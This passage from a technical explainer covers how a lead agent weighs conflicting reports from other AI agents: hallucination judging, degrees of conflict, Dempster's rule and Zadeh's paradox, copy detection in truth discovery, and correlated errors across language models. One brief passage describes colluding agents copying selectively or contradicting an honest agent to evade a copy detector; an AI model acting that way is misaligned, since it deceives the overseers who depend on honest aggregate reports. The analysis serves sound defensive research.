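The judge in that experiment also made mistakes. Manual inspection found three cases in which it gave credit for a comparison other than the planted one. Such errors do little harm if they are rare and affect all policies equally. A detector's errors do more harm when they depend on what is being studied, as happened in research on *hallucination*, the tendency of language models to state things that are false or unsupported.

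In a June 2026 preprint, Carson Rodrigues reported that the hallucination rate rose from 0.492 to 0.658 when every agent in a team could read its teammates' messages. Rodrigues described this as contamination, the spread of a wrong value from one agent to the others, but withdrew the claim in the preprint's second version, *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026). The agents' outputs from the June runs were not saved, so nobody can score them again. The corrected figures come from a later, unpublished version of the experiment, which Rodrigues re-scored in October.

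Three agents planned a trip in that experiment. The booking agent's instructions named the wrong city, and a judge flagged any statement in the agents' messages that was incompatible with one of six correct facts. Suppose the planner writes that the booking record lists Lisbon but the task says Barcelona. The planner has caught its teammate's error, yet the judge counts the mention of Lisbon as a hallucination. Agents that see more of one another's messages have more errors to report, so their scores get worse even if they believe none of those errors.

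For the re-score, three models from different companies labelled each fact in 1,832 messages. They recorded whether the agent asserted a wrong value, attributed a wrong value to somebody else, asserted the correct value or didn't mention the fact. The table gives the average share of facts for agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5.

| What counts as an error | No messages between agents | All messages shared | Change |
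|---|---|---|---|
| Any incompatible statement, original judge | 0.289 | 0.554 | +0.265 |
| Any wrong value mentioned, new judges | 0.273 | 0.473 | +0.200 |
| Wrong value attributed to another source | 0.148 | 0.369 | +0.220 |
| Wrong value asserted | 0.125 | 0.104 | −0.021 |

The change in asserted errors is not distinguishable from zero (95 per cent interval −0.046 to +0.004). Of the 50 messages in which the planner or the adviser had seen the wrong city, 49 attributed it to another source and one gave the correct city. The new labels could register real errors, because the rate of asserted errors was only 0.005 when Rodrigues gave the agents no false instructions.

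The re-score is strong evidence that the original judge measured the wrong thing, but it doesn't prove that sharing messages is harmless. It covers only ten trials with shared messages, and no human has yet checked the labels. Later results were mixed. In forty new trials per condition, asserted errors fell by 0.051 when two Claude judges had to agree and rose by 0.016 when either was enough. Agents running on Llama adopted the wrong city in two of forty messages. With the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, asserted errors fell from 0.156 to 0.018 when agents could read each other's messages, while mentions of wrong values rose by 0.228. The task also asked agents to flag discrepancies, but attributed errors still increased when that request was removed.

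Each extracted claim needs a field for the agent that asserts it. Suppose agent A writes, "B reports 386 million, but the accounts show 412 million." Without that field, a detector would record both figures as A's claims and conclude that A contradicts itself. It might also count A's report as further support for 386 million, the figure A rejects. If the system then lowered A's track record, A would do better in future by not reporting other agents' mistakes.

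### Measuring conflict between opinions

So far two claims have either conflicted or not. When the lead agent holds graded opinions, it can also measure how strongly they conflict. Subjective logic does this with the *degree of conflict*, which Griebel, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Assessment for Single-Object Tracking in Clutter Using Subjective Logic*, define for two opinions A and B as

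degree of conflict = ½ Σ |P_A(x) − P_B(x)| × (1 − u_A)(1 − u_B).

P(x) is the probability of answer x under an opinion, and u is the opinion's uncertainty. The sum measures how far apart the probabilities are, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other two factors reduce the result when either opinion has little evidence behind it.

Suppose A reports that revenue was 412 million, B reports a different figure, and one of them is right. A's record of eighteen successes and two failures gives A's claim a probability of 0.864, with an uncertainty of 0.091. B has only one success on record, so its contradicting report gives the same claim a probability of 0.333, with an uncertainty of 0.667. The distance between the two probabilities is 0.53, but the degree of conflict is only 0.16. If B had the same record as A, the degree of conflict would be 0.60, even though the two figures would be no less compatible.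 A low degree of conflict can therefore mean that the lead agent knows too little about its sources, so it should still compare the claims themselves.

The measure also helps detect when an agent has changed. Griebel and colleagues designed their system for automated cars, which must track the vehicle ahead and recognise when the tracking has become unreliable. The system keeps one opinion based on recent measurements and another based on a longer history. If the two conflict strongly enough, the recent opinion replaces the old one. For an agent with 25 successes followed by five failures, this comparison gives a degree of conflict of 0.54. If only one of the last five tasks had failed, it would be 0.16.

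A threshold has to separate such a change from ordinary bad luck. Griebel and colleagues used to set it by hand, but their later method derives it from a confidence interval, which shows how far observed frequencies are likely to stray from a reference by chance. They tested the method in simulated bad weather, so their results give no particular reason to use the same thresholds for language-model agents.

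### Zadeh's two doctors

Measuring conflict is especially important with rules that discard it. One such rule is *Dempster's rule*, part of the Dempster–Shafer theory that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed for reasoning with incomplete evidence. Each source divides one unit of weight among possible answers, and it can give weight to a set such as "meningitis or concussion" if it can't tell the two apart. To combine two sources, the rule multiplies their weights for every pair of answers and gives each product to whatever the two answers have in common. It discards the total weight, K, of pairs that have nothing in common, and divides the remaining weights by 1 − K so that they add up to 1.

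Lotfi Zadeh, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave an example of the problem with multiplying probabilities from conflicting reports. Two doctors examine a patient. One gives meningitis a probability of 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. The other gives concussion 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. The products are 0 for meningitis, 0 for concussion and 0.0001 for a tumour. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the tumour a probability of 1, even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

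| | Concussion, 0.99 | Tumour, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| **Meningitis, 0.99** | 0.9801, conflict | 0.0099, conflict |
| **Tumour, 0.01** | 0.0099, conflict | 0.0001, tumour |

*Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) shows that K is 0.9999 and the tumour receives 0.0001/0.0001, which is 1. The rule makes a tumour certain even though both doctors consider it very unlikely. Similarly, if A gave 0.99 to 412 million and B gave 0.99 to 386 million, but both gave 0.01 to 390 million, the lead agent would become certain of 390 million.

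A common reply is that users should check K, the level of conflict, before using the result. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects that this leaves the fault in the rule. *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST benchmark problem* (2024) adds an example in which the level of conflict doesn't affect the result. Suppose one doctor gives 0.9 to meningitis and 0.1 to "meningitis or concussion", while another gives 0.8 to a tumour and 0.2 to "meningitis or concussion". Dempster's rule returns the first doctor's opinion unchanged. It would do the same if the second doctor gave 0.1 to a tumour and 0.9 to "meningitis or concussion". A warning based on K would catch the first case but miss the second, even though the rule ignores the second doctor in both.

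In a stronger reply, *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) defends the logic of the result by explaining that Dempster's rule assumes fully reliable experts. One doctor rules out concussion and the other rules out meningitis, so if both are infallible, a tumour is the only possibility left, however unlikely it seemed. The example is absurd because real doctors make mistakes, and the remedy is to discount each opinion before combining them. If a doctor's reliability is r, a weight of 1 − r goes to "any of the three diagnoses".

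| Reliability of each doctor | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9999 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Even a one per cent chance that each doctor is unreliable removes the paradox. A reliability estimate based on a track record always leaves some chance of unreliability, because the Beta rule never reaches 1. A language model's stated confidence may leave no such chance, so a lead agent that multiplies stated confidences can run into Zadeh's paradox.

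Rolf Haenni argued in 2005 that the problem was how Zadeh had modelled the case. R Project's *Zadeh Example* builds on this by supposing that each doctor considered only two diseases, and that the patient has a disease named by one doctor or the other. "Meningitis or concussion" then receives a weight of 0.98, and a tumour remains barely plausible. *DSmT* objects that Haenni solved a modified example and left the original problem open. That is true, but the modification suits contradictory reports quite well. When A and B give incompatible figures, at least one of them is wrong, so a rule that requires both to be right starts from a false assumption.

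The lead agent can also skip the division by 1 − K. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, Shafer recalls that Philippe Smets, a leading researcher on the theory, avoided this step. Without the division, the tumour gets a weight of 0.0001 and 0.9999 goes to no answer at all, so the lead agent can tell that something is wrong with its sources or its list of answers.

Zadeh himself concluded that some sources should not be combined. *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (Zadeh, 1986) recasts the theory in terms of database tables, and *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Zadeh and Ralescu, 2013) uses such tables to state a condition for combining sources. The table has one row per patient and one column per source, and each entry lists the diseases that the patient might have according to that source. Two sources can be combined only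 if some such table fits both of their distributions and the two entries in every row overlap. The two doctors fail this condition because no entry in the second doctor's column can overlap with meningitis.

This condition excludes many pairs of sources, even some that only lean towards different answers. In an example from Zadeh and Ralescu, one source gives two exclusive answers weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the other gives them 1/3 and 2/3, and the two can't be combined. Two sources that assign precise probabilities to exclusive answers meet the condition only if their probabilities are identical, and then there is little point in combining them. In *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Yen (2013) replies with a different table model, in which the weights are conditional distributions and Zadeh's objection does not affect Dempster's rule.

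The fusion rule of subjective logic handles the two doctors differently because it adds evidence. If the doctors have equal weight, it gives 0.495 to meningitis, 0.495 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. This avoids the false certainty, but the result would be the same if each doctor had been undecided between meningitis and concussion. The degree of conflict is 0.99 in Zadeh's case and 0 in the other, so the lead agent has to calculate it before fusing the opinions and keep it with the result.

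## Detecting which sources copy from each other

A measure of conflict shows the lead agent that two reports disagree, but not which one to believe. Track records would help, but an open network contains many agents whose work nobody has checked, and the lead agent may have only their answers. It can't tell which agents are usually right, and so which to trust, without already knowing the right answers.

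Researchers in *truth discovery* try to break this circle. They mostly study websites that contradict one another about stock prices, flight times or book authors, and they call each website a *source*. The same methods apply to agents if several of them have answered many of the same questions.

### Judging sources and answers together

*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes the general form of the usual solution, which is a loop. A program first treats all sources as equally reliable and picks the best-supported answer to each question. It then scores each source by how often it gave the chosen answers, and picks the answers again, giving more weight to reliable sources. It repeats the last two steps until the results stop changing.

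The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published an early version in 1979, for cases where several doctors may assess the same patient differently and nobody knows the correct assessment. Their model gives each doctor a table of error rates, which shows how often that doctor reports each possible answer for each true condition. The calculation alternates between estimating the patients' conditions from the error rates and estimating the error rates from the conditions. It assumes that the doctors' mistakes are independent of each other once the true condition is fixed, an assumption that copying violates.

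In later methods a single accuracy often replaces the table. Suppose a source is right with probability A, and otherwise gives one of n false answers at random. It gives a particular answer with probability A if that answer is true, and with probability (1 − A)/n if a different answer is true. Each vote therefore multiplies the odds in favour of an answer by nA/(1 − A). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the weight of a vote is

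weight = ln(nA / (1 − A)).

With ten possible false answers, a source that is right 90 per cent of the time has a weight of 4.5, and one that is right half the time has a weight of 2.3.

The number of possible false answers to each question can change which answer wins. In an example from the survey by Li and colleagues, three sources give the birthplaces of six politicians. Two of them wrongly say Barack Obama was born in Kenya, and the third says Hawaii. Five of the six questions have a majority answer. The Hawaii source and one Kenya source each agree with the majority on four of those five, but the other Kenya source agrees on only two, so its estimated accuracy is 40 per cent. If each question has one possible false answer, that source gets a negative weight and Hawaii wins the next round. If each has ten, its weight is positive and Kenya wins.

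The revenue example is just as sensitive to its assumptions. The earlier estimate of 61 per cent for A's figure of 412 million assumed that only two figures were possible. If there are ten possible wrong figures, B and C would be unlikely to report the same one by chance, so their figure of 386 million has a probability of 85 per cent. But if C copied B, A's figure is again more likely, at 69 per cent.

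### An example with two copiers

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) added copy detection to the loop. In its example, five sources name the employers of five database researchers. Source 1 is right about all of them. Sources 4 and 5 copied everything from source 3, but source 5 introduced an error.

| Researcher | Source 1 (all true) | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
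|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

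A simple majority vote gets Dewitt, Carey and Halevy wrong, because it in effect counts source 3 three times. Weighting the votes by accuracy makes this worse. Sources 3 and 4 agree with the majority on every question, so they look the most accurate, and the next round gives their mistakes more weight.

Counting agreements isn't enough to find the copiers. Sources 3 and 5 agree on four questions, but sources 1 and 2 agree on three without any copying. Three of the four answers that sources 3 and 5 share are false, whereas sources 1 and 2 share only true answers.

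### Why shared mistakes reveal copying

Two sources that know their subject will often give the same answer because a question has only one true answer. There are many false answers, so two sources that make mistakes independently will seldom make the same one. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) compares using shared mistakes to detect copying with the way teachers catch pupils who copy in a multiple-choice test.

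A short calculation shows how strong this evidence is. Suppose two sources are each right with probability 0.8, and each question has ten equally likely false answers. If one source copies from the other, suppose it copies 80 per cent of its answers and finds the rest itself. Dong and colleagues call the copied proportion c.

If the sources are independent, both give the true answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If one is a copier, it can copy a correct answer from the other, with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, or both can find the answer separately, with probability 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.128, for a total of 0.768. A shared true answer therefore multiplies the odds of copying by 0.768/0.64 = 1.2.

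Independent sources are both wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2, and then give the same false answer one time in ten, which makes 0.004. With copying, the probability is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.004, or 0.161. A shared false answer multiplies the odds by about 40. In general, with accuracy A, the two factors are

shared true answer: 1 − c + c/A

shared false answer: 1 − c + cn/(1 − A).

When the sources give different answers, any copier must have found its own answer, so the odds of copying are multiplied by 1 − c, which here means dividing them by five.

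| What the two sources report | Effect on the odds of copying, ten false answers | Effect on the odds of copying, three false answers |
|---|---|---|
| The same true answer | × 1.2 | × 1.2 |
| The same false answer | × 40 | × 12 |
| Different answers | × 0.2 | × 0.2 |

Independent sources make the same mistake more often when a question has three possible false answers instead of ten, so a shared mistake is weaker evidence of copying. On a yes-or-no question, a shared mistake raises the odds of copying by a factor of only about 4. The factor grows with the sources' accuracy, because accurate sources rarely make the same mistake independently. If two agents are each right 95 per cent of the time and make the same one of ten possible mistakes, the odds of copying rise by a factor of 160.

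In the example, sources 3 and 4 share two true answers and three false ones. With ten possible false answers, this multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2² × 40.2³, or about 94,000. With three possible false answers, the factor would still be 2,600. Sources 1 and 2 share three true answers and differ on two, which reduces their odds of copying to 7 per cent of what they were.

### Discounting votes and repeating the loop

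Deleting a suspected copier would throw away the answers it found itself. Dong and colleagues instead reduce each of its votes to the probability that it found the answer independently. They count the sources for an answer one at a time, and the vote of each is the product of

1 − c × (probability of copying)

over all the sources already counted. If three sources agree and copying between each pair is certain, their votes are 1, 0.2 and 0.04, a total of 1.24 instead of 3. If the probability of copying is 0.4 for each pair, the total is 2.14. Working through every possible pattern of copying gives 2.08, so the shortcut is close.

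The derivation above assumes that the true answers are known, but at the start of the loop they aren't. The first round must therefore allow for a shared answer being either true or false. If the program began with an ordinary vote instead, the copied mistakes would win, and the copiers would then appear to share only true answers.

In the example, the first round puts the probability of copying at 0.87 for sources 1 and 2, which is wrong, and at 0.99 for each pair among sources 3, 4 and 5. Google beats Washington as Halevy's employer by 1.3 votes to 1.24. Once Google counts as true, sources 1 and 2 no longer seem to share a mistake. Their probability of copying drops to 0.18 in the second round, and Google now leads by 1.85 votes to 1.25. Four of the five answers are now right. Carey's employer is still wrong, because BEA wins with 1.25 votes, against one each for UC Irvine and AT&T.

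Adding accuracy to the loop corrects this last error. Source 1 gains weight as the loop accepts its other answers, and UC Irvine overtakes BEA in the fourth round. By the eleventh, the estimated accuracies are 0.97, 0.61, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.21, compared with true values of 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. This is a close match for only five questions, but the example was designed to explain the method. The loop always settles if all sources have the same accuracy. If their accuracies differ, it can alternate between two sets of answers, and the program then has to stop it.

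### Tests on bookshops, stock prices and flights

*Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) reports a test on 877 online bookshops' author lists for 1,263 books, with results checked against the covers of 100 of the books. Majority voting found the correct list for 71 per cent. Taking account of only the bookshops' accuracy raised this to 79 per cent, taking account of only the copying between them raised it to 83 per cent, and doing both raised it to 87 per cent. Also allowing for similar spellings raised it to 89 per cent. The most copied bookshops were not especially accurate, since a vote among the top ten was right for only 58 per cent of the books.

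*Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) reports a harder test, using data collected from 55 stock websites and 38 flight websites in 2011. The researchers could identify some copiers without statistics because the sites named their partners, embedded another site's search form or redirected queries to it. Eleven stock sites took their data from one company and were 92 per cent accurate. The largest groups of flight sites were much less accurate, at 71 per cent for a group of five and 53 per cent for a group of four.

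The table gives the percentage of correct answers on one day. The two loops in the middle rows also allow for similar and rounded values.

| Method | Stock | Flight |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 90.8 | 86.4 |
| Majority vote without the known copiers | 92.3 | 92.7 |
| Loop with accuracy but no copying | 91.1 | 84.4 |
| Loop with accuracy and copying | 89.2 | 94.3 |
| The same, given measured accuracies and the known copiers | 95.8 | 96.0 |

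On flights, accuracy weighting did worse than a plain vote, as in the five-source example, because it rated groups of sites that copied wrong times as accurate and sites with the right times as inaccurate. Detecting the copying corrected this, and over the whole month the full method averaged 98.7 per cent on flights, compared with 88.7 per cent for voting.

On stocks, the full method was less accurate than voting, both on that day and over the month, when it averaged 88.4 per cent against 92.2. The copying detector treated a number very close to the true one as a mistake, so sites that rounded in the same way seemed to share many mistakes, and the method discounted the votes of honest sites. The last row suggests that the formula for combining votes was sound but the estimates fed into it were inaccurate. The accuracy figures are approximate, since Li and colleagues took the correct stock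 values from a vote among five popular financial sites.

*Truth Discovery Algorithms* (Waguih and Berti-Équille, 2014) reimplemented twelve methods and compared them on five real data sets. Berti-Équille helped invent the copying method, and Dong and Srivastava worked on the stock and flight study, so neither comparison is fully independent. The results were still unflattering. Detecting copying raised the precision of accuracy weighting from 79 to 91 per cent on flight data, where voting scored 82, but lowered it from 64 to 52 per cent on weather data, where voting scored 63. Weather sites naturally report similar numbers, which again caused the method to err. Across all five data sets, the best method beat voting by an average of only three percentage points, and Waguih and Berti-Équille saw no clear benefit once they took running time into account.

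Copy-detection methods are slow because they compare every source with every other. With 10,000 simulated sources and 1,000 questions, they took about an hour and a half, while most other methods finished within 16 seconds. A lead agent with twenty helpers has only 190 pairs to compare, but a public registry with a million agents could not run the method in this form.

### A wrong majority and other failures

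The loop estimates the truth only from the sources, so if most of them are wrong in the same way, it starts from false answers and adjusts everything else to fit. This reverses the evidence of copying. Two honest agents that give the true answer against the majority appear to share a mistake, and three such answers multiply their odds of copying by about 65,000. The agents in the majority appear to share true answers, each of which multiplies their odds of copying by only 1.2.

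Waguih and Berti-Équille simulated a set of sources in which 80 per cent always gave false answers. When the false answers were concentrated on a few values, most methods did worse than random guessing. The methods improved as the false answers spread over more values and the true one stood out. Li and colleagues examined twenty errors that their best method made on real flight data, and in seven of them more than half the websites supported the wrong value.

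Outside evidence can correct such errors, but more rounds of the loop won't. Li and colleagues suggest starting from accuracies measured on a sample. The lead agent already has a small sample in its twenty checked tasks with A. Checking a few of the disputed answers would be better still, since A may be less reliable on those.

Even when copying is obvious, the answers may not show who copied from whom. The best clue is a difference in accuracy, because copied answers are as accurate as the source they came from. Suppose X is right 90 per cent of the time and Y 60 per cent. Each true answer they share multiplies the odds that Y copied X, rather than the reverse, by 1.4, and each false one multiplies the odds that X copied Y by four. If both are equally accurate, this clue is unavailable. In the five-source example, the final probabilities were 0.49 in each direction for one pair and 0.55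 against 0.44 for the others, so the method never established that source 3 was the original. This hardly affects the vote, since the copied answers are the same, but it matters if the lead agent rewards the agent that did the work. A record of when each agent answered would help, although, as Berti-Equille and colleagues note, a slow independent source can look like a copier.

Two agents may also take their answers from a third source that the lead agent never sees. In *Data Fusion*, Dong and colleagues count this as copying, which is reasonable when the aim is to weigh votes. But their method treats one of the two agents as the original and doesn't identify the third source, so the lead agent can't check that source. The method also needs a history of questions that both agents answered. B and C have only one checked task each, and agreement on a single revenue figure whose accuracy is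 unknown less than doubles the odds of copying. Asking both agents for their source would be quicker.

An agent that copies selectively can avoid detection. With c set at 0.8, disagreements count so heavily against copying that an agent copying fewer than about a third of its answers will usually look independent, unless the program also revises c as it goes. Colluding agents could exploit this by copying only the answers that matter to them. They could also contradict an honest agent on every question to cancel its vote. Berti-Equille and colleagues describe a film reviewer who does this to a rival. A detector designed only to find copying would classify the two as independent because they constantly disagree.

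None of the twelve methods can represent a source that reports somebody else's claim, so a warning about another agent's mistake could count as a vote for that mistake.

### Independent agents with the same bias

The factor of 40 holds only if every false answer is equally likely. In practice, some are much more likely than others. Li and colleagues found that differences in definition caused nearly half of the conflicts in a sample of their stock data. Some sites gave the quarterly dividend and others the annual one, so two sites that used the same definition would share the same "false" dividend for every company without copying from each other. Agents that run on the same language model may likewise misread a table in the same way.

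Dong and colleagues partly correct for this by replacing 1/n with the actual probability that two independent mistakes coincide. If half of all mistakes fall on one popular answer and the rest scatter over nine others, the factor for a shared mistake falls from 40 to about 15. The correction requires knowing which mistakes are popular. Even then, if two independent agents share a bias so strong that they always give the same answers, no calculation based on the answers alone can distinguish them from an agent and its copier.

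Weighing votes may not require knowing whether one agent copied from another. A second report should count to the extent that it could have differed from the first when the first was wrong. If both agents would have made the same mistake, the second report adds nothing, even if the second agent worked out the answer itself.

Most biases are partial, so the discount is usually only roughly right. Suppose two agents are each right 80 per cent of the time. On one question in ten, a shared bias leads both to the same false answer. On the rest they err independently, with ten possible false answers. The table shows how likely their answer is to be true when they agree.

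| Relation between the two agents | Chance that an answer they agree on is true |
|---|---|
| Independent | 99.4% |
| Shared bias on one question in ten | 88% |
| One copies everything from the other | 80% |

Given enough questions, the method would wrongly classify the biased pair as copiers and cut the weight of the second vote to a fifth. The estimated chance that their shared answer is true would then be 89 per cent, which is very close to the correct figure, whereas counting both votes in full would give 99.4 per cent. The close match is partly luck, because it depends on the numbers chosen. If the bias affected only one kind of question, applying the same discount to every question would reduce the second vote too much on the others.

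The lead agent needs to know whether C copied B or the two share a bias, because the remedies differ. If C copied B, the lead agent can ask C to search again without seeing B's answer. If they share a bias, C will find the same figure again, so the lead agent needs an agent that works in a different way. Lowering the track records of biased agents as if one had copied would also penalize two agents that both did the work.

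## Shared errors among language models

Agents that run on different language models can still share a bias, because the models learn from overlapping text and their developers train them in similar ways. The more often the agents make the same mistakes, the less the lead agent gains by asking ten of them instead of one.

### What correlation does to a vote

Condorcet's *jury theorem* of 1785 is the classic argument for asking many people rather than one. Suppose an odd number of voters, at least three, choose between two answers, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. If p is above a half, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. If p is below a half, the majority is less likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance approaches 0.

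With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If voters err independently and each is right 82 per cent of the time, a majority vote is right 91 per cent of the time with three voters and 99.3 per cent with eleven. If each is right 45 per cent of the time, a majority vote of eleven is right only 37 per cent of the time.

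Correlated errors weaken this effect. Count a right vote as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so that each vote has variance p(1 − p). The average of N independent votes has variance p(1 − p)/N. If every pair of votes has correlation ρ, each pair also contributes a covariance of ρp(1 − p), and the variance of the average becomes

p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N.

An average of independent votes would have the same variance if their number were

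effective number of votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Ten votes with a correlation of ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent votes. As the number of votes grows, the effective number of independent votes approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.5 it never exceeds two.

| Correlation ρ | 3 votes | 10 votes | 100 votes | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.01 | 2.9 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
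| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

The effective number describes the variance of an average, but it doesn't determine the accuracy of a majority vote. Suppose three agents are each wrong on 20 questions out of 100, and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. All three might be wrong together on 12 questions, with each wrong alone on another 8. The majority is wrong on 12. But each pair might instead be wrong together on 8 questions that the third agent gets right, with all three wrong on another 4 and no agent wrong alone. The correlations are the same, yet the majority is wrong on 28 questions, compared with 20 for a single agent.

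### Separate work, same mistakes

Software engineers relied on errors being independent long before language models. In *N-version programming*, which dates from 1978, several teams write the same program separately, and the output that most versions agree on is used. Interest in it has revived because language models make extra versions cheap, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

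The best-known test of the idea is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, which ran it on a million more.

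Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. On some inputs, however, eight programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, each on one test in a hundred (a higher rate than any of them had), the chance of this happening in a million tests would have been only about one in 5,500. Knight and Leveson's statistical test, quoted on Jack Ganssle's engineering blog, rejected independence at the 99 per cent level for this problem. A program counted as failing if any of its 241 outputs was wrong, so programs that failed together didn't necessarily give the same wrong answer.

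Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. When they asked the students which parts were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in language models. Two of their three datasets came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, and on Stanford's Helm, 71 had answered 14,042. For the third, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions in 1,800 pairings.

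When two models were both wrong on a Hugging Face question, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on average, compared with 13 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On Helm, the corresponding figures were 60 and 33 per cent. In the résumé test, the models' departures from human ratings correlated at about 0.65 for typical pairs from different companies. The Hugging Face and Helm figures show that a wrong answer can easily collect enough votes to win, but they are not values of ρ because they leave out how often two models are wrong on the same question.

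Random choice is also a low baseline, because test writers include plausible wrong options, but this doesn't explain why some pairs agreed much more than others. On Helm, models from the same company agreed on their mistakes 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Pairs in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often. More accurate models had more correlated errors in all three datasets, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for a shared developer. Mistakes in the answer keys could account for part of this, because accurate models would agree on correct answers that the key marks wrong. If the rest is real, the most accurate agents, which a lead agent would most want to use, are also the least able to correct each other.

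Models from different companies may not be independent. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Shared mistakes can therefore reveal related models, just as they reveal websites that copy from others.

Shared errors also distort track records when a language model judges the work. Suppose a judge accepts any answer that matches its own. The worker is right on 70 questions out of 100 and the judge on 80, with both right on 65, so both are wrong on 15. If they give the same wrong answer on nine of those, the judge accepts 74 of the worker's answers, four more than are correct. If their scores were swapped, the judge would still accept 74, six fewer than are correct. On the leaderboards, Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less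 accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

### What pooling recovers

Numerical estimates reveal a shared bias more directly than multiple-choice answers, because each error has a size and a direction. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) uses Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee the visitors to a conference drank. Fifteen open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, gave 2.5 million answers to 529 questions. The paper measures errors in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too high has an error of 1.

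Every model guessed too high on average, so pooling all fifteen left a bias as large as the average model's. If the biases had been independent, they would have partly cancelled, and pooling would have divided the bias by the square root of fifteen, about 3.87.

Each model also tended to repeat its error on a particular question. The errors in two answers by the same model had a correlation of 0.906. Thirty such answers are equivalent to 1.10 independent ones by the effective-number formula, which Fortuna and Bertalanič credit to Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling. For answers from different models, the correlation was 0.591, which makes thirty answers equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. Compared with a single copy, teams of thirty copies of one model reduced error by a median of 1.7 per cent. Unbiased, independent answers would have reduced it by 74 to 79 per cent.

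Discussion made the agents agree without making them much more accurate. After two rounds of seeing each other's answers, the spread of answers within teams of five fell by 93 per cent, but the error that a model repeats on each question was almost unchanged. Agents that revised their answers without seeing the others' improved about as much. Five matching estimates after a discussion therefore give a lead agent little evidence that the estimates are accurate.

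These models were small and ran without extended reasoning, so the exact figures may not apply to leading models. Pooling can also work better when a model's answers vary more between attempts. On a set of 15 questions about how many objects were in a container, pooling reduced one model's error by 22 per cent.

Larger models showed a similar problem on yes-or-no questions. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. The models read the same search results and decided whether each event had happened. The paper calls the OpenAI model GPT-5 Nano in the text and GPT-4o in the tables, so it is unclear which one was used.

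| Method | Correct answers, per cent |
|---|---|
| Each model alone | 81.2 to 82.4 |
| Majority vote expected from independent errors | 91 |
| Actual majority vote | 82.9 |
| Vote weighted by stated confidence | 83.4 |
| Vote after a debate | 76.1 |

The majority vote beat the best single model by six questions, which could easily be chance. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. All three models were wrong on 114 questions, compared with about seven if their errors had been independent.

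Some of these errors came from the evidence. None of the search results for one question mentioned that Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live*, so all three models said he had not. Separate searches might have helped. On another question, about cuts to Medicaid, the models had the relevant figures but all answered no because no source explicitly confirmed that the bill had become law. Separate searches would help less with the second error, unless one found that confirmation.

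The run with debate did worse than the run without it, but most of the gap was there before the debate started. Where all three models agreed before seeing each other's reasoning, they were right only 80 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for unanimous answers in the run without debate. The debate then changed only 88 individual answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. Kota attributes the poor result to models that confidently argued others out of right answers, but these figures suggest another cause.

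### A claim that correlation hardly matters

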